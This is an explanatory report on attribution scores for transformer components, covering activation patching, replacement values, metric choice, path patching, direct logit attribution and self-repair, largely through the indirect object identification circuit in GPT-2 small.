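# Attribution scores for transformer components: what they assume and where they mislead

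## What an attribution score is, and which parts of a transformer get one

An attribution score is a number that a researcher gives to one part of a neural network, or to one piece of its input, to express how much that part influenced an output. This report covers scores for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer can have hundreds of parts or billions, depending on how finely the researcher divides it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models of two to four billion parameters and counted between 234 and 1,188 large parts in each, or between 229,376 and 350,208 small ones. Counting every small part separately at each token of a long prompt gives a far larger total, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put at 2.7 billion for DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nobody can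 inspect that many parts one by one, so researchers rank them by score and study the highest-ranked, which is useful only if the scores put the right parts at the top.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

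Two kinds of block write to the stream. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between token positions. A head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to measure how well they match, then applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position. The head adds up the value vectors, which contain the information to be moved, in proportion to the weights and writes a transformed version of the sum into the stream.

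MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. Each block contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Layer normalization brings the stream to a standard scale before each block reads it, and once more at the end. A last matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the final vector into logits, one raw number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

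$$\text{logits} = \Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\, W_U$$

(This treats the final normalization as a constant. In fact its scale depends on all the outputs together, so the sum is exact only once one has fixed that scale.)

A component is any internal part that gets a score: an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a learned feature (a direction in activation space found by a separate training procedure), or an edge (the connection through which one component feeds another). A component's activation is its output on a given prompt. The gradient is the rate at which an output number changes with a tiny change in each activation. One backward pass through the network computes it for every activation at once, so gradient-based methods take little compute.

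### A prompt pair and a metric

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the task and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once in the prompt.

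This is the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt matches it in everything except the fact under study. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer. Both prompts have the same language and structure and create the same expectation that a name comes next, so any difference between the two runs must come from the names.

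A score is also defined relative to a single output number, called the metric. For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference leaves out those other words and cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that promotes names in general.

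A different corrupted prompt would pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss several for this task in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the second clause begins with "Mary" instead of "John", the answer flips but a name still repeats, so the comparison picks out components that track which name is the indirect object and where it stands. A component that only detects that some name occurs twice would score about zero, because it does the same thing in both runs. The same component can score high if the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, where no name repeats.

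### The heads behind the IOI task

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. They number heads by layer and then position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Roughly, the early heads detect that "John" is repeated, the middle heads move this information to the end of the sentence, and the late heads output the name that isn't repeated.

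| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
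| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at the same name but write against it |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little normally; take over copying when the name movers are gone |

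The evidence for the rows is uneven. It is strong for the name movers. When the researchers fed these heads names one at a time, the name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and found that the signal carries both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, with position having more than twice the effect. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less sharply focused attention, and their labels are less certain. The eight backup heads are those that passed a 2% threshold, which Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

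The table also lists only heads; Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block except the first left performance on the task mostly intact, but removing all of them after the first destroyed it. The task therefore depends on MLP blocks too, even though the table of 26 heads leaves them out.

### Three meanings of influence

A part's influence on the output can mean at least three things. It can mean how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the part, which the gradient measures. It can also mean how much the output changes when something else replaces the part. Activation patching measures this by rerunning the model with one activation replaced by its value from another prompt and recording the change in the metric. Finally, it can mean what share of the output the part contributed, which requires decomposing the output into pieces that add up to it.

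*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment produced \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second only \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, and the choice between sensitivities and shares depends on whether the goal is to decide where to invest or to explain the total.

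In that example, replacement and share still agree, because removing the first investment loses exactly the \$105,000 it produced. They stop agreeing when parts are multiplied together. For example, if $y = x_1 x_2$, the clean values $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ give $y = 12$, and corrupted values of 1 for both give $y = 1$.

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (gradient at the clean values) | 3 | 4 |
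| Replacement (12 minus $y$ after replacing one value) | 9 | 8 |
| Share of the total change of 11 | 6 | 5 |

$x_2$ ranks first by sensitivity, but $x_1$ ranks first by the other two measures. The replacement effects add up to 17, although replacing both values changes $y$ by only 11. The surplus of 6 arises because part of the joint effect comes from an interaction between the two values, and each single replacement counts that part in full. To get shares that sum to 11, one has to divide the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the table splits it evenly. Replacing $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second would instead give shares of 9 and 2, which also sum to 11, and nothing in the function favours either split.

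This case is common in transformers, because every attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. In the final residual stream, outputs add, so the share needs no such convention (normalization aside), and one can read off how far head 9.9 pushed the logits toward "Mary". But that share covers only what a head writes directly to the output. The S-inhibition heads write little there, since they act by changing where the name movers attend. Someone who looked only at shares would miss them, even though their replacement effect is large.

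*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) formalizes a local notion of attribution, close to sensitivity, and a global one, which requires the scores to account for the whole output. It proves that no map of scores over the inputs can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues found a related limit in the attribution methods they compared, none of which was a bare gradient. These methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case they all give the same scores. Their intuition is that one number per input cannot record interactions between inputs.

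Whole layers of current models show a similar split. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by how much the model's error grows when the computation skips them, and again by how much their weights change when the model learns a new task. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Skipping early layers increased error the most, while the weights of late layers changed the most. In two larger models, the rankings were almost unrelated. They conclude that such measures capture different properties and are not noisy estimates of one underlying ranking. Weight change during training is a separate question from the three above, so the result is mainly a reason to specify which kind of "importance" is meant.

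### Sign, error and faithfulness

Papers differ on signs. Throughout what follows, a positive score means that the component supports the clean answer. If $m$ is the metric, the exact patching score of a component $c$ is

$$s(c) = m(\text{clean run}) - m(\text{clean run with } c \text{ set to its corrupted value})$$

Name movers then score positive, because the logit difference falls when they lose their clean activation, and negative name movers score negative. Kramár and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their raw effects need a sign flip to match this convention, though they mostly drop the sign. A raw gradient has no sign in this sense until it is multiplied by the step from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run instead may give a different result.

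Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each component, so many methods only estimate its effect. Estimation accuracy is how closely the estimate matches the exact patching effect. A false positive is a component that the estimate ranks high although its exact effect is small, and a false negative is one with a large exact effect but a low estimate. Kramár and colleagues run exact patching on the top-ranked components, which removes the false positives. False negatives are more dangerous because they rank too low to be checked this way. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a reliability score that flags suspect estimates for correction, wherever they rank. The exact effect can also mislead, because a patch that just damages the model may shift the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as a false positive too.

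Li and Subramani compared two fast methods that multiply an activation difference by a signal from a backward pass, but use different signals. On the same examples, the two sets of component scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Most components presumably matter little, and their order could be noise, but the methods also disagreed about which components to select for a task. Only 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. If both scores are meant to estimate the patching effect, at least one of them is a poor estimate.

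A circuit is a small set of components or edges that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Its faithfulness, a score for the whole set, is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated (overwritten with a value meant to remove its information). The 26 IOI heads keep 87% of the logit difference under this test, with the MLP blocks left in place. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

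Accurate estimates do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Suppose two heads can each produce the answer alone. Replacing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so each has an exact effect of zero, and an accurate estimate is also zero. A circuit built from the top-scoring components leaves both heads out and fails at the task.

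## Activation patching: measuring an effect by replacing an activation

On the IOI prompts, activation patching goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, with Alice, Bob and Charlie, and store every component's activation at every token position.
2. Run the clean prompt, with Mary and John, and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored one, and let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream.
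4. Record the metric again and subtract it from the value in step 2.
5. Put the component back to normal and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.

With $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the score defined earlier becomes

$$s(c) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')\big)$$

where $c(x')$ is the component's activation on the corrupted prompt and the arrow stands for the overwriting. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing the output of head 9.9, a name mover, lowered the logit difference by 0.29 on average, so its score is 0.29. Replacing the output of 10.7, a negative name mover, raised the logit difference by 1.25, for a score of −1.25.

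Each prompt pair needs two ordinary runs plus one patched run per component. For 144 heads and 500 pairs, that makes 73,000 runs, which is manageable with a small model. But Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, and patching each of them would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair. At a thousand runs per second, that is about a month of computing, and a score normally averages over many pairs. This is why researchers are interested in faster methods that estimate the effect.

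### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the procedure above noising, because it puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

$$s_{\text{denoise}}(c) = m\big(x' \mid c \leftarrow c(x)\big) - m(x')$$

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

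They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still doesn't get "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour, because its stored activation comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact. So a component with a large denoising effect may only be passing on what earlier parts computed.

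When two heads are redundant, so that each can produce the answer alone, noising finds neither, but denoising either one restores the answer. Running only denoising, however, would miss the head in the Nobel circuit. On real tasks, noising and denoising can also rank the same heads differently, because a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is computing.

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompt pairs that differ in one narrow respect. This reduces the tendency of denoising to show too few components and of noising to show too many. To confirm a circuit, they recommend testing its faithfulness by noising, with prompt pairs that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

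### What to put in place of the activation

Instead of taking the replacement from a matched prompt, many studies overwrite the activation with zeros, with its mean over many prompts, or with its value on a random prompt from the same task. Zeros are neutral only if later layers treat a zero vector as no signal, and nothing in training ensures that they do. A mean may be a vector that no actual prompt produces. A random prompt supplies a realistic vector, but that vector carries information specific to the random prompt.

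Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt the model. It deletes what the component carried about the prompt, and this is the part a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing small, they replace the activation with the single constant that does the least damage on average:

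$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x \mid c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, and the loss $L$ grows as the patched output moves away from it. $a^*$ has no closed formula, but gradient descent approximates it well. They compared this "optimal ablation" with five other replacements for every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Their matched prompts replaced the original names with random distinct ones.

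| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched-prompt scores | Loss under the best constant, as a share of the loss under this value (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random task prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value from the matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

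Replacing a component's activation with either zero or the best constant removes everything the component carried about the prompt. But for the median component, the constant caused only 11.1% of the loss that zero did, so the other 89% must come from zero being a bad replacement value. The correlation column is weaker evidence because it uses the matched prompt as its standard, and other standards are possible.

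Patching from a matched prompt also tests for something narrower than patching in a constant. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that handle the landmark, or from an Italian translation to find the parts that handle the language. A constant removes both kinds of information at once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, similarly corrupts the clean prompt "The number of a's in apple is" in two ways. One version changes "apple" to "ada", and the other changes "a's" to "p's". A component that only encodes which letter to count should respond to the second change but not the first.

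The drawback of matched prompts is that somebody has to construct the pairs, and for some behaviours no good pair exists. The two prompts must also line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used patching only for corruptions that replaced or misspelled words, because the others changed the number of tokens and left no matching positions to patch. A matched prompt may also leave useful information in place. Li and Janson count it as only a partial ablation because the replacement value still depends on the original sentence.

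### Gaussian noise and the comparison of 2023

Instead of writing a second prompt, a researcher can corrupt the first one by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. The researcher then runs the model on the noisy embeddings and restores clean activations one at a time. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested whether noise and token replacement lead to the same conclusions. All its experiments used denoising, on models of up to six billion parameters.

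The factual recall experiment used 145 prompt pairs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", on GPT-2 XL. Each patch restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the landmark's name. With noise of three times the embeddings' standard deviation, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the original claim that early-middle MLP layers recall facts. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

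On IOI they used 500 prompts and corrupted only the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect across heads. For each metric, the two corruptions led to different sets of detected heads. With noise, two of the three metrics gave head 0.10 a strongly negative effect, although this head detects the repeated name and helps with the task.

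The problem seems to be that the noise disturbed more than the information about the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, while noise made the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. They call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever the tokens can be aligned.

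On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, however, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by a factor of up to four. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, token replacement detected five heads by logit difference and noise detected eight, with three in common. No simple correction would turn one method's results into the other's.

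Later work supports the suspicion about early layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compared noise with neutral replacement words and got matching results in late layers but not in early ones, where noise disrupted the inputs of the heads under study. Li and Janson reran the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy embeddings, which concentrated the effect in fewer layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, against a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

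### The choice of metric

The same patched run gives different scores under different metrics. Probability is the most misleading metric because it depends exponentially on the logits. A component that makes the same contribution in two cases, adding 2 to the right answer's logit, raises the answer's probability from 27% to 73% in one but only from 0.1% to 0.7% in the other.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the answer. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment, token replacement left "Mary" with a probability of 3%, so restoring a negative name mover could lower it by at most three percentage points. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below the detection threshold of 2.7. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.05%, so this metric could not detect either negative name mover,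 though the logit difference still detected both.

Log probability tracks the logits better, but it hardly rises once the right answer is already much the most likely. Unlike the logit difference, it also rises when a component promotes names in general. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's, so it includes changes that have nothing to do with Mary or John. In noising, any change raises it, so it can't separate a component that helps from one that hinders. Accuracy registers only the component that happens to change the answer, even when ten others contributed just as much.

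Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no time compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They also suggest looking at the two logits separately, to catch patches that merely damage the model and so lower the logit of a wrong answer that the corrupted run had favoured.

Many papers then divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. This assumes a sizeable gap, because dividing by a small one can turn small fluctuations into enormous percentages. *Language-Switching Triggers* therefore reports plain logit differences for its control prompts with scrambled triggers, on which the two runs barely differ.

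### Token positions, layer windows and paths

A researcher also has to decide which tokens to corrupt and where to patch. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of corruption and metric missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When they instead left the second "John" alone and changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, the logit difference identified all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. Corrupting the second "John" changes which name is repeated, while the random names change the names themselves, which most affects the heads that copy them.

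Patching a head at all positions at once gives one score per head. Patching each position separately shows where the head acts, but takes more computation as the prompt gets longer. The results for each position also depend on the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of MLP layers at the last token of a landmark's name with the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. Support for the claim that models recall facts at the last token of the subject therefore depends partly on the choice of metric.

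Restoring single positions can also limit which examples a study uses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) overwrote the embeddings of a model's answer with mean values, then restored one later position at a time to see which could bring back the model's stated confidence. Low confidence had little room to fall, so the study used only answers given with high confidence, and its results apply only to those.

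Restoring several layers together makes effects larger. In GPT-2 XL, windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. Such a score applies to the window as a whole, so it can't be divided among the layers or assigned to the middle one.

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, while path patching changes it for only one. Because the residual stream is a sum, patching a direct connection only requires subtracting the sender's clean output from what the receiver reads and adding the corrupted output, leaving the stream unchanged for other components. This can show whether head A acts on the output through head B, or acts directly while B merely amplifies the result, which ordinary patching can't distinguish. However, path patching involves many more tests. GPT-2 small has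 144 heads but 9,504 connections from one head to another in a later layer, or 28,512 counting the query, key and value inputs separately.

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and tested it on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The usual explanation is that their queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, while their keys come from a head that marks each position with the token before it. In a small two-layer model, the researchers left these paths into the two induction heads intact and replaced the activations along all other paths into them with activations from unrelated text. The explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Patching the two heads as wholes would have shown that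 they matter, but not how much of their effect the explanation covers.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched run mixes parts of two computations, and the mixture may be a state that the model never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens easily. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that nearly every shape contains two points whose mixture falls outside it; the exception is a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common interventions on actual models, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

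This divergence is harmless if the unnatural part of the activation doesn't affect later computation. In the simplest case, the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the later layers receive the same input as they would without $v$. More generally, a divergence doesn't undermine a claim about a part of the network if it leaves that part's output unchanged. It can still undermine a claim about the steps inside that part, since changes to two steps may cancel out.

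A patch is harmful when it produces the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The unit outputs zero on all natural inputs of both classes, A and B. They then take the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, the other units output zero, and the network answers A. The patched score of 0.5 looks normal because natural class A inputs score 0.25 or 0.5, but it comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in how the network recognises class A.

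A divergence can also have no effect in some contexts but change the output in others. In an extended version of the example, the patched network answers A when a context value is below 0.75 and switches to a third class above that. The context value alone could not produce that class below 1. A test in one context would not reveal the switch. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

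Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for harmful cases in four language models of up to seven billion parameters. They reran patches that had changed the answer while keeping later MLP neurons within their normal range for that answer. If the answer had depended on abnormal activity, this restriction should have removed much of the model's preference for it. For patches that replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position, the restriction never reduced the preference by more than the size of a typical preference. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but less so about methods that search for a single direction to patch.

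Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in the same models to measure what the test misses. It caught 80% to 94% of the cases in which a route drove individual neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. The test also covers only neurons at the final token. Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones is no substitute, because on one of the two tasks, patches that worked through a planted route tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine patches did.

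Even a patch that keeps the model in an ordinary state measures only the effect of the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that induction head 5.5 ranked second of 144 heads when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, but all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 when it merely swapped the names. Both rankings were computed without approximation, but a patching effect is exact only for one contrast, one metric and one replacement value. A fast estimate that reproduces it perfectly is accurate only for those same choices.

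## Direct contributions, self-repair and interactions: why single effects do not add up

A patching score includes the response of every later layer. Direct logit attribution leaves that response out. It takes the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at the last token and measures how far this vector alone moves the logit difference:

$$d(c) = \frac{o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

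Here $o_c$ is the component's output, $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final layer normalization divides the stream in the clean run. The other steps of the normalization are linear, so researchers fold them into the columns. If the output is $(3, 1)$, the columns are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $\sigma$ is 2, the component raises the logit difference by $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$.

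These direct contributions add up to the model's logit difference, apart from a constant, and one ordinary run is enough to compute them all.

The method misses indirect effects, such as those of the S-inhibition heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that a component can contribute directly only at the token position where the model makes its prediction. The duplicate-token heads' output at the second "John" therefore scores exactly zero, because an attention head still has to move it to the final "to".

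### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution also assumes that a vector stays in the stream once a component has written it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that this is false for head 0.2 of GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the stream $a$ by computing $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if all of it is there and 0 if none is. For head 0.2, the value stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell almost to 0 at the attention heads of the third.

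Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output. They were responding to head 0.2. When the researchers subtracted its output from the values that these six heads read, the ratio after that layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components do this kind of "memory management", clearing old vectors to make room for new ones, because many components share a stream with few dimensions (512 in GELU-4L).

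Direct logit attribution assigns head 0.2 a contribution and the erasing heads an opposite one. On the model's top two predictions in 30 sample texts, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to add.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave head 0.2 a clear role in preferring "bottom" to "top". But the head's contribution stayed the same when they fed it 300 random samples of unrelated text instead, while the contributions of the four other highest-scoring heads changed drastically. Head 0.2's output happens to point toward "bottom" whatever the sentence is about, and later heads remove most of it.

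This is one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push cancels out, and running activation patching as well.

### Self-repair

For most layers of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that removing the layer lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect a drop at least that large, and a larger one if later components depend on the layer. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

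When the researchers ablated an attention layer, later layers made up for much of the loss in two ways. Another attention layer further on increased its own direct contribution, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less once the attention layer promoting that answer was gone. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct contribution closely predicted the size of the response, explaining 92% of its variance. The responses occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of backup heads.

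A component can have a large direct contribution and no removal effect for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with the equation $y = x + f$. Here $x$ is the component's output, which normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is the response of later layers. If $f = -x$, later layers cancel the component's output, and $y$ is 0 with or without the component. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when the component is removed, later layers replace the missing output, and $y$ is always $u$. The component has a direct contribution of $u$ and a removal effect of 0 in both cases, but it normally produces the output $y$ only in the second case.

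Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied between tokens. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

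Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP block. If $S$ is the scale of the final layer normalization before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, then for a head with nothing else downstream

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The change is then $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the loss.

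The scale tends to fall because a head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. On the tokens where one late head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale fell 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with one from other text, 99% of the time with a mean, and every time with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough indication because the fraction varies so much. They suggest freezing the scale during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

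A few MLP neurons do much of the remaining repair. They normally cancel part of the head's output, and they cancel less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

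### When self-repair hides a component

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is often harmless when the goal is to find a circuit. A few components matter far more than the others, so they usually stay near the top of the ranking even after losing most of their score. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the 70% figure, noting that the remaining 30% of a large effect is still easy to see. The argument fails if the repair is complete or varies a lot between components.

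Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found nearly complete repair in small models. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI prompts and split the drop in the logit difference, $H$, exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes. $R$ is the change in heads that normally suppress the predicted name, $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalization.

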